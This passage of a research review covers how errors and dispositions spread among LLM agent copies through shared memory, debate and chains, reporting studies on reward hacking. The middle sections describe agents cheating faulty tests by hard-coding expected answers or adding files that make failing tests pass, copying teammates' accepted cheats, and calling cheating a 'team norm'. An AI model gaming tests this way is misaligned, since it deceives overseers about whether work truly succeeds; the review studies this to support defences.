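Xu and colleagues also measured the share of a model's originally correct answers that became wrong. For GPT-5, they report that this share fell from 31% in the short term to 1.7% in the long term when the other agents had roles. The second figure is hard to accept because it conflicts with the error rate of 39%. GPT-5 got 18% of the questions wrong on its own, so losing 1.7% of its correct answers would raise its error rate to 19% at most. The figures for most other models conflict in the same way under this protocol.

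The results for agents without roles are consistent. GPT-5 also recovered there, with its share falling from 27% to 3%, but most other models kept much more of the damage in their summaries. The average over all 13 models fell only from 50% to 39%, and the share for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 62% to 85%. Because the false messages were scripted, these results measure how a model reacts to a group that is wrong, but they don't show how often a group of copies would go wrong by itself.

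When Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false messages from agents with roles, the share of correct answers it lost in the short term fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But the model had learned to reject other agents in general. When they argued for the right answer, it got wrong 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Training on a mixture of false and correct messages largely solved this problem. The model then lost 21.5% of its correct answers when the messages were false and 1.1% when they were correct.

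### How rewriting spoils good lessons

A memory can also get worse even when every experience that goes into it is sound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it had already solved without a memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19 puzzles.

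Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the later drop in accuracy, because some of those successes were lucky. Comparing rounds avoids this problem. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs fell from 55.1% after the first round of rewriting to 38.5% after the tenth.

Newer models do not escape the decline. Zhang and colleagues let four of them inspect, revise and delete their own memories as they saw fit:

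| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, but by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without one. With constant g and n, the simple model cannot produce this rise and fall, because V moves steadily towards n/g from wherever it starts. As the memory fills up, rewriting either adds more error or corrects less. Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from unrelated tasks, dropped the conditions under which a lesson holds, and drew overly narrow rules from runs of similar cases. A fuller memory contains more unrelated lessons to merge, which might explain why the harm came late.

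A lesson can become false when it loses a condition. For example, "Rerun the payment test if the server was restarting" is sound advice, but it becomes unsound when shortened to "Rerun the payment test." A memory can also lose the record of how certain a claim was. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) follows memories through repeated rewriting and reports growing changes in when an event happens and in whether it is planned, uncertain or real. In one example, a person's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it.

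Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how memory products store tentative remarks, such as one that a colleague called Alice has been promoted to administrator. Two commercial products, mem0 and LangMem, always rewrote such remarks as plain facts, while a store that kept the original words never did. In another test, Alice lost her administrator rights in a session that never reached the memory. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the stored fact and wrongly granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the correction came in the same session as the remark, both products updated the memory and the agent made no such mistakes.

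Kwon then varied the wording of the false claim. When the claim was stated flatly, all five models tested granted 81% of requests. Adding that the claim came from a user made a clear difference for only one model. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%. In these small, hand-built tests, losing the doubtful wording did more harm than losing the source.

### Testing a lesson before saving it

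The most direct remedy is to reduce n by checking each lesson first. In Chen and colleagues' method, the system tries out the memory with the new lesson included and saves the lesson only if a measured error score falls. They prove that the error then goes to zero under three assumptions:

- A perfect score guarantees that no real error is left.
- As long as there is error, copies have a large enough chance of proposing an improvement. This chance may shrink as the error does, which slows progress.
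- Each accepted lesson removes, on average, at least a fixed share of the remaining error.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. The payment test, for example, passes most of the time even though the fault is still there.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the check needs information from outside the text. The note "Rerun until it passes" helps if the test is unreliable but does harm if the fault is real. A copy that judges the note only by reading it has to treat it the same way in both situations. Suppose the error starts at 0.2. Accepting the note moves it halfway to 0 in the first situation, which gives 0.1, and halfway to 1 in the second, which gives 0.6. Rejecting the note leaves the error at 0.2 in both. However intelligent the copy is, it can't guarantee an improvement in both situations, but a test under heavy traffic would show which situation it is in. The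 result doesn't cover claims that the text itself can establish, such as a theorem presented with its full proof.

Their experiments used teams of agents running MiniMax-M2.7:

| Rule for saving lessons | Harmful lessons saved | Helpful lessons saved | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save none | – | – | 0.65 |
| Save all | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Save what a model approves after reading it | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
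| Save what improves the measured result | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

Even an unfiltered memory was better here than no memory. Testing the lessons filtered out about 15% of the helpful ones, while judging them by their text alone filtered out 27% and let through far more harmful ones.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, pairs of agents using Kimi K2.5 fixed 58.4% of the faults when they saved every lesson to shared memory and 72.2% when they saved only tested ones. A single agent without shared memory had fixed 70.8% in a public run. That run was not part of the same experiment, but it suggests that most of the gain from testing lessons came from avoiding the harm of bad ones.

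Unreliable tests need repeating. When the outcome depended partly on chance, a single trial let through 28% of the harmful lessons, and five trials let through 7%. The copy that relied on one pass of the payment test made the same kind of mistake. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes a way to measure the damage such mistakes do. The experimenter randomly assigns a good or bad outcome to a decision of known quality, has a model write a lesson from it, and gives two readers the same evidence but shows the lesson to only one. Any average difference between readers who saw the lesson and readers who didn't is then due to the lesson.

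A less demanding check compares each new entry with a protected set of core facts and rejects any entry that contradicts them. Lam and colleagues propose this but warn that it could also block real changes, such as a user's new address. The check would not have stopped the note about the payment test unless the core facts already mentioned the fault.

### Keeping sources and doubts

A later copy can check a lesson already in memory if there is a record of where it came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes storing each decision with the part of the work log that supports it, and each lesson with a statement of when it applies and when it doesn't. This makes entries longer, but a copy that reads "Rerun until it passes" could then see that the evidence was one rerun in light traffic.

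Labeling a memory as unreliable works less well than giving the model a second source to check it against. When Kwon marked a correct memory as unverified, models needlessly referred between 0% and 74% of decisions to someone else. When Kwon told them not to trust the memory at all, they referred every decision, so they made no mistakes but also got no use from the memory. When they also had a reliable staff directory, all three models tested decided every case correctly, whether the memory was right or wrong. However, the directory was accurate by design. A second note adds no protection if the copy that wrote it had read the first one.

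### Deleting entries, or never storing lessons

Deletion raises g, but only if the system can tell which entries are bad. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged those results against known solutions, success rose by 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points across the three agents. When a language model judged them, success rose by 0.7 points on hospital records but fell by 3.0 points on driving and 7.6 on network attacks, because the model sometimes removed useful records. Deleting rarely retrieved records was safer. It shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and never lowered success by more than 1.5 points.

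Losing a needed memory can do as much harm as having a false one. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, a distorted memory raised the failure rate on questions that depended on it by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing the correct memory raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points.

Deleting an entry may also come too late if it has already shaped others. Wang and colleagues traced each stored lesson back to the earlier lessons that agents had read while producing the evidence for it. In most of the six settings, lessons that traced back to a harmful-looking one were more likely to look harmful themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. This is consistent with errors passing from one lesson to the next, but does not prove it. A lesson looked harmful if agents that retrieved it failed more often, and difficult tasks could explain those failures for both the earlier and later lessons.

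Their own remedy is to stop storing lessons. The agents keep only logs of what they did and how it turned out. Before a new task, an agent may write advice for itself from the relevant logs, and it discards that advice afterwards. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that kept the advice for later tasks:

| Model and task | Advice kept | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 26.7% | 54.7% |
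| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Agents have to work out the same lesson each time, but they didn't need more model calls overall than agents with other kinds of memory. Errors can still return through the logs, because a copy that followed bad advice leaves a log of what it did.

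Screening lessons was not a full substitute for discarding them. When GPT-5.5 screened lessons before they entered a conventional memory, success on the shopping task rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding a fixed set of screened lessons to the system that normally discards lessons lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Discarding every lesson would also waste the good ones. On 30 tasks in another benchmark, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with false ones. In this small test, the false lessons did little direct harm, and most of the gap between the results with correct and false lessons came from the benefit of the correct ones.

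### Separating memories

A wrong note does less damage if fewer copies read it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which describes a commercial memory service, lists risks of sharing such as outdated facts that keep spreading, contradictions that nobody resolves, and lost sources. The service limits which agents can read an entry and marks facts as inactive when newer ones contradict them.

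Separating lessons by subject has the best evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons worked better when the model wrote them separately for each type of task than when it mixed the types together. Little is lost if lessons from one type of task wouldn't help with another. In the shop, separation would keep advice about an unreliable display test from turning into advice about payments.

Separating the memory by copy has a bigger drawback. If each of the ten copies had its own notebook, the one that found the real fault could not warn the others. Separate notebooks also would not lower n/g unless copies wrote fewer errors or corrected more of them. But they would keep the copies' evidence independent. In *Is this machine playing?*, different agents wrote down different false beliefs and some wrote down none, so comparing their notes could expose the errors. Copies could get some of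 the benefits of both sharing and independence by keeping each lesson in their own notebooks until they have tested it.

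## How cheating spreads through a shared record of work

A shared memory can spread a disposition as well as a false lesson. One example is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. In the online shop, a copy would be reward hacking if it hard-coded the answer that the payment test expects. Other copies can read that code and see that it passed, and they may do the same, even if a fresh copy would not.

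*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once per round in which it submitted work. Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a test for an addition program might expect 2 + 2 to give 5. Correct code would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for that input only. The instructions forbade this, along with changing or bypassing the tests. They allowed agents to write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead.

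Agents in teams could open a shared record, a file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled an entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, and the instructions included one sentence explaining this. On these problems, the software labelled cheats "accepted" and correct code "rejected".

### From one cheat to most of a team

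Copies that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. If each copy cheated independently at that rate, about 80% of the four-member teams would have at least one cheat in the record by the second round. The true share is probably lower, because copies of one model tend to cheat on the same problems. Among copies that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

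In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 copies of one model chose the same name for a branch of code. Because copies can be this alike, some that saw a teammate's cheat would probably have cheated on the same problem anyway, so the record had less influence than the gap between 94% and 4% suggests.

Vaid removed this difficulty by planting records with a chosen number of accepted cheats:

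| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points, and seeing two more added little. Nearly half the copies of GPT-5.6 Luna cheated without seeing any cheat, so the change from 7% to 94% is not all due to the teammate's example.

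Cheating spread even without acceptance labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds on one problem. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time.

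A single cheater among 256 agents is a much smaller share than most of the committed minorities that overturned a name in the naming games. But in those games the established name earned points, whereas here the honest answer always failed a test. When copies saw six honest teammates fail and nobody cheat, 14% of them cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Some of the growth of cheating in the networks may therefore have come from seeing honest work fail.

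### Permission or know-how

A copy that reads an accepted cheat can learn that the system lets such code through, which Vaid calls permission, and how to get past the test, which Vaid calls a method. Several of the experiments changed only one part of the record, which helps to separate the two explanations.

Permission increased cheating even when copies had no example to follow. Among copies that worked alone and read only the sentence about how acceptance works, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 among copies that worked in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. The difference between working alone and in teams probably matters little, since copies that worked alone without the sentence cheated only about 7% of the time.

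An example of cheating had an effect even when nothing indicated that the cheat had been accepted. When the record contained a cheat but no labels, and the instructions did not explain acceptance, 54 of 84 copies cheated. When the record contained both the cheat and the labels, and the instructions explained acceptance, 81 of 84 copies cheated.

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
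|---|---|---|
| No sign of acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Acceptance explained or shown | 44% | 96% |

These four figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Signs of acceptance multiplied the odds of cheating by about 13 when no cheat was in view and by about 15 when one was. Seeing a cheat multiplied the odds by about 29 without signs of acceptance and by about 34 with them. Each cause seems to raise the odds on its own, and their combined effect is roughly the product of their separate effects.

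A cheat could also influence a reader because a teammate wrote it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Showing single copies a working cheat as a snippet with no author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 copies followed an accepted cheat presented as a teammate's work, but 72 of 84 also followed it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. So a copy that rereads its own work log might be nearly as easily influenced as one that reads a teammate's.

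Copies of the model imitated the same cheat more often when the record showed that it had been accepted. The rate fell from 96% to 68% when the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Removing only the labels lowered it to 88%, and removing only the sentence about acceptance lowered it to 81%. These two removals may have had little effect because a copy could still infer from the remaining part that the cheat had passed.

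In another test, an AI reviewer read and labeled each submission, and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 copies that then saw a cheat (34%) also cheated. Nearly all of the copies saw the word "rejected", so permission can't easily explain this. But the rejected code still contained a way to pass the visible test, which no honest solution could pass.

Acceptance had less effect on copying with a note that the test was known to be faulty than with a header describing the record as information only. The note lowered copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The header lowered it from 86% to 80% for GPT-4.1.

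The copies often cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating, although a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behaviour. Vaid also looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the internal activity that appears when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 is working alone and 1 is receiving explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this result adds little to the evidence from the experiments with labels.

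### Warnings before and after acceptance

Honest agents could slow the spread by posting in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rule forbade the cheat. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, one such warning reduced the number of copies that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect (53 of 84 cheated).

A second warning reduced cheating further. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 copies also cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. In the networks, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

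The same warning reduced cheating much less once the software had accepted the cheat. It divided the odds of cheating by about 25 in the main comparison, but only by about 7 after an acceptance. After one warning, 20% of copies cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if the software had accepted it.

The higher rate of cheating without a warning also mattered. If 97% of copies would cheat without a warning, dividing the odds by 7 leaves 82% cheating, and even dividing them by 25 leaves 56%. If 64% would cheat, dividing the odds by 7 leaves about 20%. A warning that keeps most copies from cheating before an acceptance can therefore leave most of them cheating after one, even if it divides the odds by the same factor.

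An honest agent's ABORT note, placed in the record above its own code, had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 copies cheated, compared with 81 without it. The cheat had already been accepted in that experiment's record, which probably explains most of why the note did worse than warnings in chat. A chat warning under the same condition also left 82% cheating.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before it is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might stop the remaining copying, but this has not been tested. Repeating the original instructions may not be a good substitute. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents drifted towards antisocial play in group games that reward exploitation, and that repeating their system prompt often made the drift worse.

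### Where the habit did not carry over

If seeing a cheat changes a copy's disposition, the copy should also be more likely to cheat on later work. Vaid gave copies a second problem in the same conversation, so the first was still in their context. The record for the second problem was empty. Of the copies that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty.

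The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only the first copy's written notes, with 39% cheating compared with 32% in the control group. With 168 copies in each group, the standard error of this gap is about five percentage points, so the notes may have had no effect or a moderate one. Notes did seem to pass on the attitudes of overworked copies, but those copies had been asked to reflect on their experience.

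Cheating spread through the networks on only one of the two problems. On the other, used in about a third of the network sessions, all 3,055 agents followed the rule even though a planted agent kept cheating. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the other experiments, and every task had a test that honest code could not pass. The results show how readily copies follow a cheat under these conditions, but not how often a deployed group would meet such conditions.

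### Some models copy and others refuse

Copying was common in all the OpenAI models Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, so it had clearly noticed the problem and chosen to be honest about it.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different order between Claude and GPT models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, so Claude models are not necessarily safer in general. They first trained small open models to cheat on programming tests. One of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, cheated mostly by adding a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Other models then read some of its passing submissions from other tasks before writing their own code. In a second experiment, the cheating model and another model solved a series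 of tasks and recorded their code and results in a shared memory.

The table shows how often the other models' code contained a confirmed cheat, meaning that it used a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check:

| Model | After reading 3 submissions | After reading 10 submissions | With a shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% | 29% |
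| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0.4% | 0% |

Several differences between the studies could explain the change in order. The Claude models were older. Vaid's instructions explicitly forbade manipulating the tests, while the coders' instructions had no such rule. A copied configuration file may have been easier to accept because it can look like ordinary test equipment. The other source model, Gemma-3-12B, mostly cheated by ending the test program early, and models copied this less often.

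GPT-5.5's cheating rate was low on first attempts, but a developer who checked only those would have missed the cheating that followed failures. When its first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it went on to cheat in 15% of cases after reading three submissions and in 25% after reading ten.

Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when a small amount of cheating grows as each group of copies reads the previous group's passing work. Let x be the share of that work that cheats, and let each copy read k pieces of it. While x is small, the chance that a copy reads a cheat is about kx. If θ is the probability that it then submits a cheat of its own, and u is the probability that it passes when it has seen no cheats, the next share is approximately

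x_next = (kθ/u) · x

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.8, the factor is 0.625, so a 4% share of cheats falls to 2.5% and then to 1.6%. On harder tasks with u = 0.3, the factor is 1.67, and the share rises to 6.7% and then to 11%. The copies are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on the harder tasks they produce less honest work to dilute the cheats. Vaid's problems are the most favourable case for spread, because honest code never passes and so every accepted entry is a cheat.

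Code review reduced cheating in the final product. When Hu and colleagues asked coders to check whether their own code really solved the problem, every model submitted fewer cheats, although most still submitted some. Separate reviewer agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. Signs that code has been accepted can therefore mislead reviewers as well as later copies.

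### Good examples and early decisions

An honest example can also spread. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams similar programming tasks with one faulty test. Each team had three copies of one model and a scripted fourth member. After every copy had run its tests once, the fourth member posted that it had cheated, posted that it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or posted nothing. Teams were assigned at random, so differences in temptation between them can't explain the results.

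| Model | Cheated with a silent teammate | Cheated with an honest teammate | Cheated with a cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these models cheated far more often than Vaid's copies did alone. Their instructions may explain this. Every copy was told that the team would accept its work if all the tests passed, and that its three previous attempts had failed. The instructions forbade changing the test file but did not explicitly forbid special cases in the code.

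The teammate could influence only models that had not yet settled on an approach. In 86% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the expected wrong answer into its code before the first test run, and none of its copies read the teammate's message. DeepSeek and Qwen usually tried an honest solution first. An honest example may therefore need to reach a copy before it starts work.

Some copies also adopted the cheating teammate's justification. Among copies that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after reading the teammate's claim that everyone did it, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. Some called it the "team norm", although only one scripted teammate had mentioned it. About 90% of the two Claude models' final reports disclosed the teammate's cheating, compared with no more than 20% for any other model.

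Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that cheating passed between the three ordinary copies, but only 60 of 1,260 copies posted anything in the chat. In Vaid's teams, the record displayed everyone's code automatically, so a copy could influence the others without sending them a message.

Whether a rule-breaker is punished can matter as much as the example it sets. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose suppliers under an environmental rule that made the permitted suppliers more expensive. When the fine was small and unlikely to be enforced, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8% of the time. After news that a peer company had been fined, it followed the rule 92% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was clear for only two models.

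Tests of single agents do not measure this kind of influence. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), models working alone exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending strongly on how developers had trained them. But a model that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more once it inherits someone else's work. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, and in 40% to 95% when they had to continue an unsafe plan already under way.

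Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents copy each other's cheating or are each tempted to cheat anyway. OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face cited "peers doing it". But Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that they probably found the shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

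## How ideas change as they pass along a chain of copies

In Vaid's experiments, copies that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again, but most of this effect disappeared when a fresh copy took over with only their notes. In a chain of copies, this handover happens many times. Each copy reads what the previous one wrote, forms a view and writes something for the next, and only the first copy sees where the idea came from. Small changes at each step could add up to a large change in the idea, but under some conditions mathematicians can predict its final form.

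### Why a chain returns to the learners' prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed such chains to study how languages evolve. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing anything. It hears some sentences, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences in that language for the next learner. They proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain started with.

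The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. Suppose fresh copies give an 80% probability to the view that the shop's failing payment test points to a real fault, and 20% to the view that it is harmless. Each copy settles on one view and leaves a one-line note, which matches its view 90% of the time. A copy that reads "harmless" gives that view a probability of

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

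A copy that reads "real fault" gives "harmless" only 3%. Allowing for wrong notes, a copy that believes the test is harmless passes this belief on 63% of the time. A copy that believes in a real fault has a successor that believes "harmless" 9% of the time. If x(n) is the probability that the copy after n hops believes the test is harmless, then

x(n+1) = 0.626 · x(n) + 0.094 · (1 − x(n))

If the first copy is certain that the test is harmless, the solution is

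x(n) = 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.532ⁿ

The probability falls from 100% to 63%, 43%, 32%, 26% and, after five hops, 23%. The first copy's view enters the chain once, while the prior acts on every copy. How quickly the prior wins depends on how accurate the notes are:

| Notes that match the writer's view | After 1 hop | After 5 hops | After 20 hops | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 34% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
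| 90% | 63% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| 99% | 95% | 79% | 43% | 20% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, belief drifted without returning to where it started, because the copies kept everything they had picked up in earlier rounds. In a chain, a fresh copy takes over at each hop and starts from the prior. Drift therefore cancels on average, although in one chain in five the latest copy will still believe the test is harmless. The chain also loses correct discoveries as quickly as mistakes, unless later copies can check the discoveries for themselves.

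The theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior and know how reliable the messages are. It also assumes that the chain can eventually move from any belief to any other, which is not true when notes are always accurate. Copies of one model come closer to sharing a prior than people do. But Griffiths and Kalish define the prior to include everything that makes a belief easier or harder to adopt, which for a copy includes its instructions. If every copy reads the same misleading notebook before joining the chain, the chain converges to the view of a copy that has read the notebook.

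Copies must also choose between views at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If each copy instead adopts the more likely view, the result depends on how accurate the notes are. When notes are right 90% of the time, every copy adopts the view in its note, so the prior has no effect and the chain ends at 50%. When notes are right 75% of the time, a note favouring "harmless" raises its probability to only 43%, so no copy ever adopts it.

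Reading several notes at once can also change the outcome. Suppose each copy in a very large group reads three notes by different authors but treats them as one author's work. If everyone starts by believing that the test is harmless and notes are right 90% of the time, the share of believers falls to about 4%, below the 20% among fresh copies. If notes are right 99% of the time, nearly everyone keeps the starting belief. Convergence to the prior is therefore a safer prediction for a single chain than for a shared notebook.

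People seem to behave much as the theorem predicts. Kalish and colleagues (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had participants learn the relation between two quantities from examples that the previous participant had produced. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), whatever rule the chains started with, they converged within one to four participants on the rule that one quantity rises in proportion to the other. The paper adds that later work found similar patterns in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule, because they too learn and reproduce information imperfectly.

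### Telephone games with language models

Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly either, so researchers have tested them with versions of the children's telephone game. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 copies, using six models. The copies in some chains rephrased the text, while those in others took inspiration from it or continued it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

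To find where the chains were heading, the researchers fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s · initial

If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly converges to I/(1 − s). They call this value an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − s. The two-belief chain above has the same form for a single hop, with I = 0.094 and s = 0.532, so its attractor is the prior, 0.2. The hidden-anchor model also has this form when all the copies agree.

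Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero, as expected of models trained to be polite. Positivity changed little when copies only rephrased the text. Attraction was stronger when copies took inspiration from the text, and strongest when they continued it, because a copy with more freedom adds more of its own tendencies at each step.

The effect of one step did not reliably predict the effect of many. After a single step of the inspiration task, Mistral 7B's texts looked less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Perez and colleagues also compared two models with versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction training strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and moved the attractors for length and difficulty, which is further evidence that training helps determine where a chain ends.

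A chain of copies can lose many factual details early and few after that. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library repairs along 100 chains, each made of 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed near nine. Names, places and the main sum of money tended to survive, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. Asking the last copy to write for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details.

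Some of this loss came from the instruction, which asked each copy to share "the important parts". But the model chose what was important, and it left out much of what a reader would need to judge the claims. In a separate study, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence. A tentative note would therefore become more certain in tone along such a chain, and an overconfident one less so. People who read the final versions rated them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

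*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model always picks the most probable next token, repeated rewriting usually ends in a sentence that no longer changes or in a short cycle of sentences. Where such a chain ends can depend on its starting text, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortion in translation chains grew with the length of the chain, and often with the number of languages or models in it.

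If a model's chains converge to its prior, researchers can use them to measure that prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes running a chain long enough and treating its later answers as samples from the prior. Before deploying a chain of copies, a developer could use this method to estimate where it will end up. The paper cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, so the estimate might apply only to the particular task and prompt.

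### Checking an inherited judgement

Working agents can often check an inherited judgement against evidence, unlike copies in a telephone game, which have only the message. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had three agents in turn judge whether a Taiwanese official should be removed in a recall vote. The study covered 32 officials and used a scale from −1 (strongly against removal) to 1 (strongly for). Every agent read the same official evidence, but only the first also read ten social media comments, most of them in favour of removal.

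The researchers compared each chain with a matching one in which no agent saw the comments. The comments moved the first agent's stance by 0.171 towards removal. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, less than half of the original shift. More of the shift remained when every agent could read the comments.

The agents seemed to move back toward their own reading of each case. In 366 of 576 handovers, the agent inherited a stance that differed from the one it would have reached from the evidence alone. In those cases it changed the stance 42% of the time, and on average it moved 24% of the way back to its own view. It moved further when the disagreement was larger. A chain of three agents is too short to show whether the stance would return all the way in a longer chain.

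Copies of one model corrected each other less often than different models did. An agent repeated the inherited stance in 76% of handovers when the sender was the same model and in 53% when it was a different one. Copies might be more easily persuaded by each other's reasoning, but the sender's stance is also more likely to match what its copy would have concluded alone, which leaves less to correct.

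Most of the influence passed through the written reasons. When the later agents received the full message, their stances were on average 0.097 higher than the evidence alone would have produced. This fell to 0.021 when they received only the stance and a confidence rating, and to 0.067 when they received only the reasons. Passing on only a conclusion may therefore spread less drift, but the next copy would have no argument to check.

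### Messages that ask their readers to pass them on

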